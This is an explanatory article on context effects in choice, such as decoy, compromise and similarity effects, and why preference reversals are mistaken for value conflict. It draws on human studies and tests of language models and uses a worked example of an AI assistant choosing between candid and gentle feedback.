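# Context effects in choice and how they are mistaken for value conflict

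## What value conflict and context effects are

An agent may choose one option on one occasion and its rival on another, although neither option has changed. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal, and value conflict and context effects are two explanations for it. An agent has a *value conflict* when it holds two or more standing evaluations that rank the same options differently. For example, a person may want both to tell a friend the truth and to spare the friend's feelings. A *context effect* is a change in choice caused by the other options offered or by the presentation, while the options being compared stay the same.

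Researchers in psychology, economics and marketing have studied context effects for decades, mostly in people. Some use the term only when an extra alternative alters the preference between two others, as Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. Others also use it for the effects of changing the wording of a question, the order of a list or the kind of answer requested.

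Suppose a user gives an AI assistant a short story and asks for an opinion. The assistant has two draft replies. The candid one tells the user that the second half of the plot does not work. The gentle one praises the dialogue and suggests another look at the ending. The candid reply is more honest and the gentle one is kinder, and the assistant sends the gentle one. Later, the assistant gets the same request and has a third draft as well as the same two. This time it sends the candid reply.

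The reversal is not enough to establish whether honesty and kindness conflict in the assistant. They may, and the third draft may have changed which one prevailed. But an assistant without this conflict could have made the same two choices, and one with a severe conflict might never have made them.

### Preferences, menus and frames

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, so an agent prefers X to Y when the agent ranks X higher, regardless of which is better in some impersonal sense. A *utility* is a number that represents such a ranking, with the preferred option getting the higher number. Utility in this sense does not imply pleasure.

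Agents often compare options in several respects. Someone choosing a building design may rank the candidates by cost, fire safety and looks. Philosophers call each of these rankings a partial preference, and the ranking that takes everything into account a total preference. Two partial preferences conflict when one ranks X strictly above Y and the other ranks Y strictly above X. A common way to form a total preference from conflicting partial ones is to score each option on each value, multiply each score by that value's weight, and add the results. Suppose a candid reply scores 9 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while a gentle reply scores 4 and 8. If each value has a weight of 0.5, the gentle reply wins by 6 to 5.5.

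The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view of Payne, Bettman and Johnson that people construct their total preferences when they are asked for them, so the framing of the question helps create the preference it was meant to uncover. On that view, the assistant may have had no overall ranking of its two drafts until it received the request.

A *menu* is the set of options in one choice, and a *frame* is a way of describing or asking about the choice that leaves its facts unchanged. An agent may choose differently when asked the same question again, so P(x | menu, frame) denotes the probability that it picks x from that menu in that frame. Researchers estimate this probability by asking the same question many times. With some language models, they can instead compute it from the scores the model assigns to each possible answer.

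### Independence and regularity

In this invented example, the assistant receives the request hundreds of times, always framed the same way, and its choices divide as follows.

| Menu | Candid | Gentle | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and gentle only | 40% | 60% | – |
| With a second gentle reply | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| With a clumsier candid reply | 55% | 40% | 5% |

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the condition that adding a third option does not change the choice, or the odds, between the first two. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) distinguishes a weaker version, which concerns only the order of the choice probabilities, from a stronger one that the psychologist Duncan Luce formulated, which requires their ratio to stay constant. Adding a second gentle reply violates both. The odds of the first gentle reply against the candid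 one fall from 60:40 (1.5) to 31:38 (about 0.8), so the candid reply takes the lead. This is not very odd, since the two gentle replies are similar and split the same supporters.

*Regularity* is the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on how retailers should choose their stock, reports that researchers commonly regard it as the weakest form of rational choice. Adding the second gentle reply is consistent with regularity, because both of the original replies lost share. Adding the clumsier candid reply violates it, because the good candid reply's share rises from 40 to 55 per cent. This increase in an option's share when a worse version of it is added is called the decoy effect.

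Luce's ratio condition implies regularity. If the odds among the old options never change, a new option must take share from each of them in proportion, so none can gain. The weaker order condition does not imply regularity. If adding the third reply had changed the shares of gentle and candid from 60 and 40 to 65 and 32, the gentle reply would have kept its lead, but regularity would still have failed because its share rose.

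An agent that breaks these conditions may still have a coherent ranking of options when it chooses between two at a time. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, separates two failures that a standard test of rational choice lumps together. In one, the agent's choices from pairs do not form a coherent ranking, for instance because it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the other, the pairwise ranking is coherent but does not explain what the agent picks from larger menus. The assistant's reversal is evidence only of a mismatch between its choice from the pair and its choice from the larger menu.

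### A fixed value plus noise

Economists' standard model of an agent that doesn't always make the same choice is the *random utility model*. Each option has a fixed average value, noise raises or lowers that value on each occasion, and the agent picks the option with the highest value at that moment. The agent can therefore often choose an option with a lower average. For example, if the gentle reply averages 6 and the candid one 5.5, and each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point, the agent will choose the candid reply about 36 per cent of the time.

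Yet no amount of this kind of noise can violate regularity. On any one occasion, the noise fixes the values of all three replies, whether or not the third is on the menu. If the candid reply has the highest value of the three, it would also be chosen over the gentle one alone. On some other occasions, the candid reply beats the gentle one but loses to the third. Adding the third reply can therefore lower the probability that the candid reply is chosen, but cannot raise it.

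The proof assumes only that adding a reply doesn't change the distribution of the existing replies' values. The noise can be correlated across replies. If the values of two gentle replies rise and fall together, the two mostly take choices from each other, so a random utility model can violate independence while still satisfying regularity. The noise can also include shifts in priorities. An assistant that cares more about honesty on some days and more about kindness on others still satisfies regularity, as long as the day's weights don't depend on the menu. Simple wavering between two values therefore can't explain why adding a clumsier candid reply would make the assistant choose the good one more often.

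Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the usual rule by which a language model draws its next word is mathematically identical to a random utility model, with the language model's internal scores as the average values and the sampling temperature as the size of the noise. The identity holds within one prompt. Adding an option to the menu creates a new prompt, for which the model computes new scores, so the odds between the original options can change. To test whether they do, Buchanan and Foster compared the odds between two investment portfolios before and after adding a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. On their index, 1 means that the odds did not change. The averages for twelve models ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. For a single comparison, an index of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about fifteen,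 and an index of 0.920 means that they changed by less than a fifth.

### Four sources of inconsistency

The simplest source of inconsistent choices is noise near indifference. When an agent values two options about equally, a very small influence can change its choice. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people who see the same pair of gambles twice, with roughly equal expected values but different risks, change their choice in about a quarter of cases. In an experiment by John Hey, 53 people made the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions. They reversed 11 per cent of their choices between the first and second sessions, and still reversed 9 per cent between the fourth and fifth. Hey's participants could not say they were indifferent, so some of these reversals may be random choices between gambles they valued equally.

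Another source is a change in the weights that an agent gives to its values. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how language models choose what to tell someone whose cake was bad, a case close to the running example. They modelled the choice of words as a weighted sum of three utilities, for conveying the truth, for making the listener feel good, and for appearing to strike a certain balance between the two, and fitted the weights to the language models' answers. When a prompt told the models to be informative, or to make the person feel good, the weights moved in the expected direction, and further than people's weights did under the same instructions. An explicit instruction is a good reason for such a shift, which would otherwise look like inconsistency.

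Noise and shifting weights can produce similar records of choices, but repeating the choices helps to separate them. In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of trials but may change between blocks. They therefore count reversals within a block as error.

Presentation alone can also change a choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) holds that a model whose choice flips when the experimenter relabels or reorders the options is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. That seems too quick, because most of the thirty models in the study were almost perfectly stable under relabelling at some time horizons and less stable at others, as one would also expect if they had preferences but were sometimes close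 to indifferent. Buchanan and Foster found a sharper version of this pattern when they offered twelve models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Nine of the models put on average more than 95 per cent of the probability on one label, yet all twelve ranked the better portfolio higher when one was better on both counts.

Finally, a change of choice may be a sensible response to what the chooser learns from the menu. In Luce and Raiffa's example, which Schenone retells, a diner orders chicken over steak tartare but switches to the tartare on learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs, because frog legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Similarly, if the assistant's third draft contained a note that the story goes to a publisher tomorrow, that note would be enough to explain the switch to candour.

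These sources are hard to tell apart in practice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five language models the same paired choices inside different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. On average, about 61 per cent of the fifty outcomes they tested changed rank between at least two of the tasks. In a simpler experiment on ranking countries, with one of the models, a new task changed the choices significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons, while a paraphrase did so in 10 per cent. They leave open whether the models' preferences shift, which would be a change of weights, or whether the models make a different guess about what the user expects, which might be quite reasonable.

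### Why conflict and inconsistency are different things

Conflict is a relation between an agent's values. Inconsistency is a relation between its choices. Either can occur without the other.

An assistant may care a great deal about both honesty and kindness and always weigh them in the same way. Every bad short story it reviews brings the two values into conflict, and in that sense its conflict is as deep as can be. But because its weights are fixed, as long as the gentle reply has a clearly higher weighted total, the assistant will always send it, even if a third, lower-scoring draft is added. Steedman and Krause proved that no rule that uses only rankings can combine several partial preferences into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting four plausible conditions. An agent that tallies rankings can therefore end up without such a ranking even when each of its values ranks the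 options completely and transitively. An agent that adds up weighted scores avoids this problem, provided that an option's scores do not depend on which other options are available.

An assistant that cares only about honesty can still violate regularity if it doesn't notice every draft. Suppose it often notices only the gentle reply and sends that. Adding a clumsier candid draft draws its attention to the good candid one, which it recognises as more honest and so sends more often than before. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) develops this idea formally and shows that limited attention can produce violations that no random utility model allows. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) reaches a similar result for agents that have a single utility function and must expend effort to learn about their options. In a worked example, adding a fourth option raises the probability of choosing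 one of the original three.

Anyone who measures an agent's conflict by its inconsistency will therefore miss the conflict in the torn but steady assistant and wrongly attribute a good deal of it to the single-minded but inattentive one. A developer who makes this mistake may retrain the assistant's values, which will not fix a reversal caused by the layout of its drafts.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained simple classifiers to read moral verdicts from a model's internal activity, one for an ethics of rules and one for an ethics of consequences. They sampled ten answers to each scenario on which the two classifiers confidently disagreed, and found that the answers varied more than on the scenarios where the classifiers disagreed least. Value conflict could explain this. But Xu and colleagues caution that difficult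 scenarios might cause both the classifiers' disagreement and the variation in answers, and that their classifiers rely in part on surface features of the test items. The available answers to a difficult scenario are often about equally good, and then the model's answers will vary whether or not two values conflict.

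## How a clearly worse option changes the choice between two others

In the invented figures above, adding a clumsier candid reply produced a decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect. It has caused more controversy than any other context effect, according to Hasan and colleagues.

The effect needs three options that differ in two respects. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one. The *target* and the *competitor* are each better in one respect, so neither dominates the other. The target dominates the third option, the *decoy*, but the competitor does not.

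| Reply | Role | Honesty | Kindness | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Target | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Gentle | Competitor | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Clumsier candid | Decoy | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

On a grid with honesty increasing to the right and kindness increasing upward, the candid reply is at the lower right and the gentle reply is at the upper left. Any draft below and to the left of the candid reply is worse than it in both respects, but it is a decoy only if it is also more honest than the gentle reply. A draft that scored 3 for honesty and 1 for kindness would be worse than both replies in both respects, so it would favour neither. No weighting of honesty and kindness makes the decoy the best of the three, so an assistant that scores each draft separately can ignore it.

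### The evidence that decoys work

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the effect in 1982 in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, rolls of film and television sets, each described by two attributes, and compared choices made with and without a decoy. The decoy raised the target's share, although hardly anyone chose the decoy. Most theories of the time predicted the reverse, because they held that a new option takes customers mainly from the option it most resembles, which here is the target. Rath and Marupudi, in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, add that the 1982 effect appeared in individuals' choices as well as in the overall shares.

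A more recent experiment clearly shows how the effect breaks regularity. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, asked about 1,500 people to imagine shopping for olive oil and pick a bottle from a photograph. Bigger bottles cost more. One group saw a big bottle and a small one, both full. Two other groups also saw a decoy with the same size and price as one of the full bottles but less oil inside.

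| Decoy in the photograph | Chose the big full bottle | Chose the small full bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Big, partly filled | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Small, partly filled | 19.9% | 80.1% |

If regularity held, adding a third bottle could not raise the big bottle's share above 42.5 per cent, apart from sampling error, but the share rose to 69.9 per cent. These percentages leave out the 24 people who chose a decoy. Even if all 24 had been in the group with the big decoy, the big full bottle's share would still have been 66.5 per cent. The photographs were assigned at random, so the figures imply that about a quarter of these shoppers would have taken the small bottle from the pair and the big one from the trio. A random utility model cannot produce this result unless its values depend on the menu.

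### How a useless option could matter

One explanation is that people judge a difference against the range of values among the options. With two drafts, kindness runs from 2 to 8, so the candid reply's 6-point shortfall fills the whole range. The clumsier draft scores 1 and stretches the range to 7 points, so the same shortfall fills only six-sevenths of it and may look less serious. Researchers call a decoy that works only in this way a range decoy. A frequency decoy sits between the target and the competitor on the attribute where the target is stronger, and so makes the target's lead there look bigger. The clumsier draft works in both ways, since its honesty score of 8 also lies between the other drafts' scores of 4 and 9.

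People may also use the decoy to justify their choice. It is hard to justify putting honesty before kindness, or the reverse, but easy to say that the candid draft is better than the clumsier one. Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that the effect was stronger in people who expected to have to justify their choices to others. If this explanation is right, a decoy can change the choice without changing how honest or kind any draft seems.

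In other theories, the chooser compares every pair of options. One that Hasan and colleagues describe gives more weight to comparisons between similar options. The target is similar to the decoy and clearly better, so this comparison counts heavily in its favour. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, use a simpler model that counts only wins. The candid reply clearly beats the clumsier one, while the gentle reply has no clear win because each of its rivals is more honest and less kind. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gets a similar result by adding up each option's ranks on the attributes.

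The decoy might also work by attracting attention. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models a person who considers both the target and the decoy after noticing either one. Adding the decoy therefore makes the person more likely to consider the target. The inattentive assistant in the previous section behaved similarly. The model also covers *phantom decoys*, which the chooser can see but cannot have, such as a sold-out product.

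### The relative-advantage model

Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson turned the idea of pairwise comparison into a formula in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993). In their model, an option's value on a menu is its own weighted score plus a bonus for how well it compares with everything else on the menu:

V(x, menu) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + θ × [sum of R(x, y) over every other option y]

R(x, y) = A(x, y) / (A(x, y) + D(x, y))

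Here x₁ and x₂ are the option's scores on the two attributes, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A is the total of x's advantages over y, and D is the total of its disadvantages. The relative advantage R is 1 when x dominates y and 0 when y dominates x. The number θ sets how much comparisons matter. In the full model, a disadvantage can count for more than an advantage of the same size, but the following example counts them equally and sets θ to 3.

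The candid reply is 5 points more honest than the gentle one and 6 points less kind, so its relative advantage is 5/11.

| | Candid | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Own weighted score | 5.5 | 6 |
| Relative advantage over the other | 5/11 | 6/11 |
| **Value with two drafts** | **6.86** | **7.64** |
| Relative advantage over the decoy | 1 | 7/11 |
| **Value with three drafts** | **9.86** | **9.55** |

The gentle reply scores highest when there are only two drafts, but adding the decoy puts the candid reply first. The decoy scores lowest, at 5.59. The candid reply gains 3 points from the comparison with the decoy, while the gentle reply gains only about 1.9 because it is kinder than the decoy but less honest. Any θ above about 1.8 produces the same reversal.

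The assistant's value conflict and weights are the same on both menus. If θ were zero, the conflict would remain but the reversal would disappear. Someone who saw only the choices could easily mistake the reversal for a change in weights, since raising the weight of honesty from 0.50 to 0.55 would produce the same switch without any decoy effect.

### The dispute over how general the effect is

By 2014 marketing courses routinely taught the decoy effect, but two groups of researchers reported that they often could not find it. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that it occurs only when numbers describe the options. They showed people pictures of apples and oranges and added a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as a decoy. The decoy did not make people more likely to choose the better fruit of the same kind. The effect also did not appear when they presented information in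 pie charts. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn often failed to find it with pictures and verbal descriptions, for example when they offered Coca-Cola and Sprite along with a lesser-known cola.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that a decoy works only under certain conditions. As Rath and colleagues summarise the reply, the effect may fail if people already have a strong preference between the two main options, cannot easily see that the target dominates the decoy, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. People might well dislike a mouldy apple too strongly for it to work as a decoy, for example. The reply is plausible, but it makes the effect harder to test, because experimenters who don't check the conditions beforehand can explain away any null result.

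Later experiments tested such conditions directly. Brendl and colleagues proposed that what matters is whether the options differ in quantity or quality, not whether they are shown as pictures. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but one colour cannot be twice another. With pictured quantities, the effect persisted when the experimenters added price tags, changed the order of the bottles or put the competitor between the target and its decoy. It also appeared with seats in an auditorium, where moving the decoy from the left to the right raised the share of the right-hand target from 39.8 to 58.4 per cent. In experiments with 6,005 adults that used pictured qualities such as colour, the decoy instead reduced the target's share, which researchers call a repulsion effect. This may happen because people treat the target and the decoy as two examples of one kind, and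 the bad example makes the good one look worse.

Rath and colleagues look instead at how easily people can see that the competitor is better than the decoy. If people can see at once that both main options are better than the decoy, the decoy does not favour the target. They asked students which of two star-like shapes needed less sand to fill out into a square, and which of two rectangles was larger. With the stars, students were 18 percentage points better at rejecting the decoy when they compared it with the target than with the competitor. With the rectangles, the difference was only 8.5 points. When other students chose among three shapes, the stars produced a clear decoy effect and the rectangles only a weak, non-significant one.

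Rath and Marupudi tested the effect using only fractions, because some pairs of fractions are much harder to compare than others. They found the effect only when the decoy was hard to compare with the competitor. This undermines the simple claim that the effect occurs with numbers but not with pictures.

These tasks had correct answers, so the students had no reason to weigh one value against another, but the decoy still changed what they chose. Similar effects occur in frogs, honeybees and slime moulds, even though slime moulds don't have conflicting values in the ordinary sense.

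Hasan and colleagues tried to settle how presentation influences the effect with a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection. Participants chose between apartments shown as numbers or as graphs, in different orders and layouts. The effect was robust across these conditions, though its size depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. Grouping the information by apartment or by attribute made no difference to its size, although earlier experiments had suggested that this grouping could make the effect vanish.

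The effect is therefore real but far from universal. It is hard to apply to the assistant's drafts, because honesty and kindness in prose are more like qualities than measured quantities, and drafts don't come with numerical scores. A clumsier candid draft might lead a human writer to choose the better candid one, but it might just as easily make candour itself look bad.

### Whether the effect disappears once preferences settle

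Many psychologists have explained context effects by proposing that people construct their preferences when asked for them. If this is right, a decoy effect is a sign of unsettled preferences, and the effect should fade as people learn what they like.

Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested this with online workers who chose between small jobs. Each job consisted of counting shapes on a series of screens, with a bonus for good counting. The jobs differed in the number of screens and the number of shapes on each. For example, one job had three screens of sixteen shapes and another had four screens of twelve, so both came to 48 shapes. In some blocks of trials the workers had to do the job they had just chosen, and in others they only chose. They always knew exactly what each job involved, but by doing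 it they could learn how much they minded a long job or a crowded screen.

The workers still showed context effects after gaining this experience. Liu and Trueblood suggest that the workers learned how much weight to give each attribute, and their simulations with unequal weights reproduced the choices well. So a person can apparently learn such weights and still judge options by comparing them with each other.

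In this study, decoys tended to hurt the target, the reverse of the usual effect. A third experiment with consumer goods and gambles also produced reversed effects, even though nobody got to experience what they chose, so experience probably did not cause the reversal. But because the ordinary decoy effect did not appear, the study cannot show that it survives learning. An hour of counting circles may also settle a taste for short jobs without telling us much about convictions that someone has held for years. The study still weakens the inference that a context effect means a person's values are unsettled.

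### Decoys and language models

Older OpenAI models already showed this effect. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter. One prompt was for a nursing job, and the candidates had the following experience.

| Candidate | Role | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Target | 3 years | 6 years |
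| B | Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The experiment covered six occupations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both strongly favoured candidates in certain positions and with certain letters, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged each model's choices over all six orders of the candidates. Adding the decoy raised the target's probability in every occupation for GPT-3.5 and in all but mechanical engineer for GPT-4, which showed a larger average effect. For mechanical engineer, the effect appeared when the decoy had the same educational degree as the target. A warning about decoys in the prompt did not remove the effect.

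These results are not evidence of a conflict between two values in the model. According to the prompt, the two qualifications were equally important, and nurses A and B each had nine years of experience in total. The candidates were therefore tied by design, and a small influence can have the most effect when options are tied. In a few occupations, however, the models clearly favoured one of the two candidates even without a decoy.

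*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for four context effects: attraction, repulsion, compromise (an option gains by becoming the middle one) and similarity (a new option takes share mainly from the one it resembles). The models showed all four, although the positions at which an added option helped or hurt differed somewhat from those in people. The models also remained sensitive to context when the prompt asked for suggestions or for lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use them.

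A weakness of all these experiments is that a model may have read hundreds of descriptions of the decoy effect. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote new product choices that could not have been in the training data. They gave these choices to 501 people and 501 "digital twins", which were language models each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Each person and twin chose once from a pair of printers, televisions or telephone plans, once from a menu with a decoy and once from a menu designed to produce the compromise effect.

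The decoy significantly increased people's choices of the target. It had no significant effect on the twins' choices, and the estimate was slightly negative. On the compromise menu, people showed no effect overall, though those who took longer to answer did, and the twins showed a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one expected. The twins therefore did not reproduce the behaviour of the people they were meant to copy. Their response to the decoy is weak evidence that they were immune to decoys, because they chose the target far more often than people did overall, and an option that is already a strong favourite has little room to gain. Huber, Payne and Puto had named a strong prior preference as one of the conditions in which a decoy fails.

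Tests from 2026 show that newer models still respond to options that ought not to matter, but often in a different pattern from the classic decoy effect. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Jev had to choose the right label for texts such as customers' messages to a bank, and the researchers added a label similar to the strongest wrong answer. The odds moved about 10 per cent towards the right answer, because the new label took probability from the wrong answer it resembled. An attraction effect would have moved the odds towards that wrong answer. However, the added labels were similar to the wrong answer without being clearly worse versions of it, so this result is weak evidence about true decoys.

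An option that almost nobody wants can also affect a survey of values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a question about how important family is in one's life. Without "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 75 per cent to "very important" and 15 per cent to "not very important". With it, the figures might be 84 and 7 per cent. Adding an answer with almost no support then raises the share of "very important" by 9 points, which breaks regularity. A researcher who compared models across the two versions of the questionnaire could easily conclude that one was more devoted to family than another.

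The third portfolio that Buchanan and Foster added to their menus was worse than both of the others, so it was not a decoy either. Such an option usually has little influence on people's choices, and Valkanova and Yordanov found the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, however, the third portfolio often changed the odds between the other two. Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged 0.503 on the index described earlier. In a single comparison, that value means the odds changed by a factor of about three. The models with the strongest bias towards one label also tended to have the most unstable odds, and Buchanan and Foster suspect that both problems come from sensitivity to position. They conclude that a model's ranking of the portfolios stays fairly stable but the strength of its preference varies, so the added option changes the choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

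## How middle options and near-duplicates shift a choice

Adding an option can change what people choose even when the new option is no worse than the existing ones. An existing option often gains share when the new one makes it the middle option, and usually loses share when the new one closely resembles it.

### The compromise effect

In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky reported an experiment with Minolta cameras. One group chose between a basic and a mid-range model, using pictures, prices and descriptions from a shop's catalogue. A second group could also choose the top model.

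| Camera | Price | Share of two | Share of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Mid-range | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Top | $469.99 | – | 21% |

The mid-range camera went from being as popular as the basic one to more than two and a half times as popular. This *compromise effect* clearly violates independence. It is much weaker evidence against regularity, because the mid-range camera's own share rose by only 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 110 people in each group.

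Oddly, the top camera drew its buyers from the basic camera. Simonson and Tversky show that, under plausible conditions, a new top model should take customers mainly from the mid-range model if people simply pick the option they value most. Someone with a fixed ranking who switches from the basic camera to the top one must rank the mid-range camera last, and it is hard to believe that a fifth of buyers do.

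Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had already found the effect among 372 students. One test used five calculators, each with more functions and a higher risk of breaking down than the one before. Each student saw three neighbouring models. The one with 16 functions got 26 per cent of choices when it was the simplest of the three and 48 per cent when it was in the middle. Across eleven such comparisons, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were significant.

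He also tested the effect of listing an option that nobody could choose. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the list included an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour one. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours, only 40 per cent did.

Reviews of this research consistently find the effect but give no single figure for its size. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, when an option became the middle one, it gained both in its own share and relative to its old rival. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) covers 142 experimental observations and also finds that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, but the strength of the effect varied with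 the researchers' methods by up to three times its average. Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations. The compromise effect reliably changed the ratio between two options but only weakly raised the middle option's own share, much as with the cameras.

A middle option can take more share from one neighbour than from the other. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, 51 per cent of people chose a cheap cassette player and 49 per cent an expensive one when those were the only options. When a mid-priced player was added, the cheap one's share fell to 9 per cent and the expensive one's to 43. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people avoid the lowest quality on offer but do not much mind the highest price.

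Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, but Sharpe, Staelin and Huber had the same people choose from several soft drink menus. Participants chose to drink more when the smallest size was removed or a larger one was added.

### Why the middle option gains

Simonson and Tversky's explanation is *extremeness aversion*. People compare the options with one another, and a disadvantage weighs more than an advantage of the same size. An extreme option has a large disadvantage against the opposite extreme, while the middle option has only small ones.

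Suppose the assistant writes a blunt third draft that lists every fault in the story. It scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, so it is more honest but less kind than the candid draft. Suppose also that the assistant compares each draft with every other, adding the points by which that draft is ahead and subtracting twice the points by which it is behind.

| | Candid (9, 2) | Gentle (4, 8) | Blunt (10, 0) |
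|---|---|---|---|
| Against candid | – | 6 − 10 = −4 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Against gentle | 5 − 12 = −7 | – | 6 − 16 = −10 |
| Against blunt | 2 − 2 = 0 | 8 − 12 = −4 | – |
| **Total with two drafts** | **−7** | **−4** | – |
| **Total with three drafts** | **−7** | **−8** | **−13** |

The gentle draft beats the candid one when they are the only options, but adding the blunt draft puts the candid one ahead. The gentle draft is 6 points less honest than the blunt one, and disadvantages count twice as much as advantages. If they counted equally, the gentle draft would win both times.

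Simonson proposed in 1989 that people look for a choice they can defend. He asked a hundred other students to predict how a class would judge various choices. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism but not to be easier to justify, perhaps because it is not the best at anything. Some described people who tend to pick the middle as "wishy washy". When 21 students thought aloud while choosing, most of those who took the middle option gave its position as their reason. However, expecting to justify a choice did not significantly strengthen the compromise effect in the main study, although it had done so in a pilot and did strengthen the decoy effect. The evidence for Simonson's explanation is therefore weaker for the compromise effect than for the decoy effect.

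The middle option may also be a compromise between two values. *Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) models the chooser as two preference rankings that bargain with each other. Each ranking's list of acceptable options starts with only its favourite, and both lists add their next-best option, one at a time, until they share one. With three drafts, honesty starts with the blunt one and kindness with the gentle one. Both then add the candid draft, which wins. With only the candid and gentle drafts, both lists reach the same two options at the same step, so they tie. The two values do conflict here, but adding the blunt draft changes neither of them.

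*Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) reports that people see an option with equal ratings on both attributes as the compromise, even when it is not the middle option. A draft that scored 6 for honesty and 6 for kindness might therefore be favored as the compromise on almost any menu.

Other accounts rely on what people learn or where they look. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a proposal that people know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's and use the menu to infer the average taste. That proposal cannot easily explain the camera result, because the effect also appeared when everyone had looked through the same five cameras before choosing. In *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023), a simulated chooser shows the compromise effect because it spends more time comparing similar options. The same paper notes that small changes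 in where the options appear on a screen can cancel or reverse context effects. The compromise effect also reversed in the counting jobs that Liu and Trueblood offered to online workers.

As with decoys, the assistant's switch to the candid draft does not necessarily mean that it now cares more about honesty. A developer also cannot assume that a language model will favour the middle option as people do. The GPT models in Xie and colleagues' experiments did, but the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study did the opposite.

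### Near-duplicates and the similarity effect

A new option takes share mainly from the option it most resembles. Tversky described this *similarity effect* in 1972, and it works against the compromise effect. The blunt draft makes the candid draft the middle option, but it may also take some of the candid draft's supporters because it appeals to the same taste for honesty. To limit this effect, Simonson made some of the televisions and apartments he added very different from the existing ones.

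Several similar options at the end of a range can also make that end look less extreme. Across the nine studies in *Seemingly More Extreme* (9,671 participants), people chose more extreme options from larger menus. The larger menus tended to contain several options near each end, so the extreme ones no longer stood out.

The economist Gerard Debreu used near-duplicates in 1960 to criticise Luce's theory of choice. In the version best known from transport research, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Luce's theory requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at one to one, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each option gets a third and driving falls from 50 to 33 per cent. It would be more natural for the commuter to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the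 time.

Under Luce's rule, each option has a fixed strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. In the running example, the candid draft has a strength of 40 and the gentle one 60. Adding an exact copy of the gentle draft adds another 60 to the total, so the probability of choosing the candid draft falls from 40 per cent to 40/160, or 25 per cent.

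In Tversky's alternative, *elimination by aspects*, the chooser picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left or no feature distinguishes those that remain. Suppose the assistant starts with frankness 40 per cent of the time and warmth 60 per cent of the time. Starting with frankness leaves only the candid draft. Starting with warmth leaves the gentle draft and its copy, and the assistant picks between them at random.

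| Menu and rule | Candid | Gentle | Copy of gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | 40% | 60% | – |
| With a copy, Luce's rule | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
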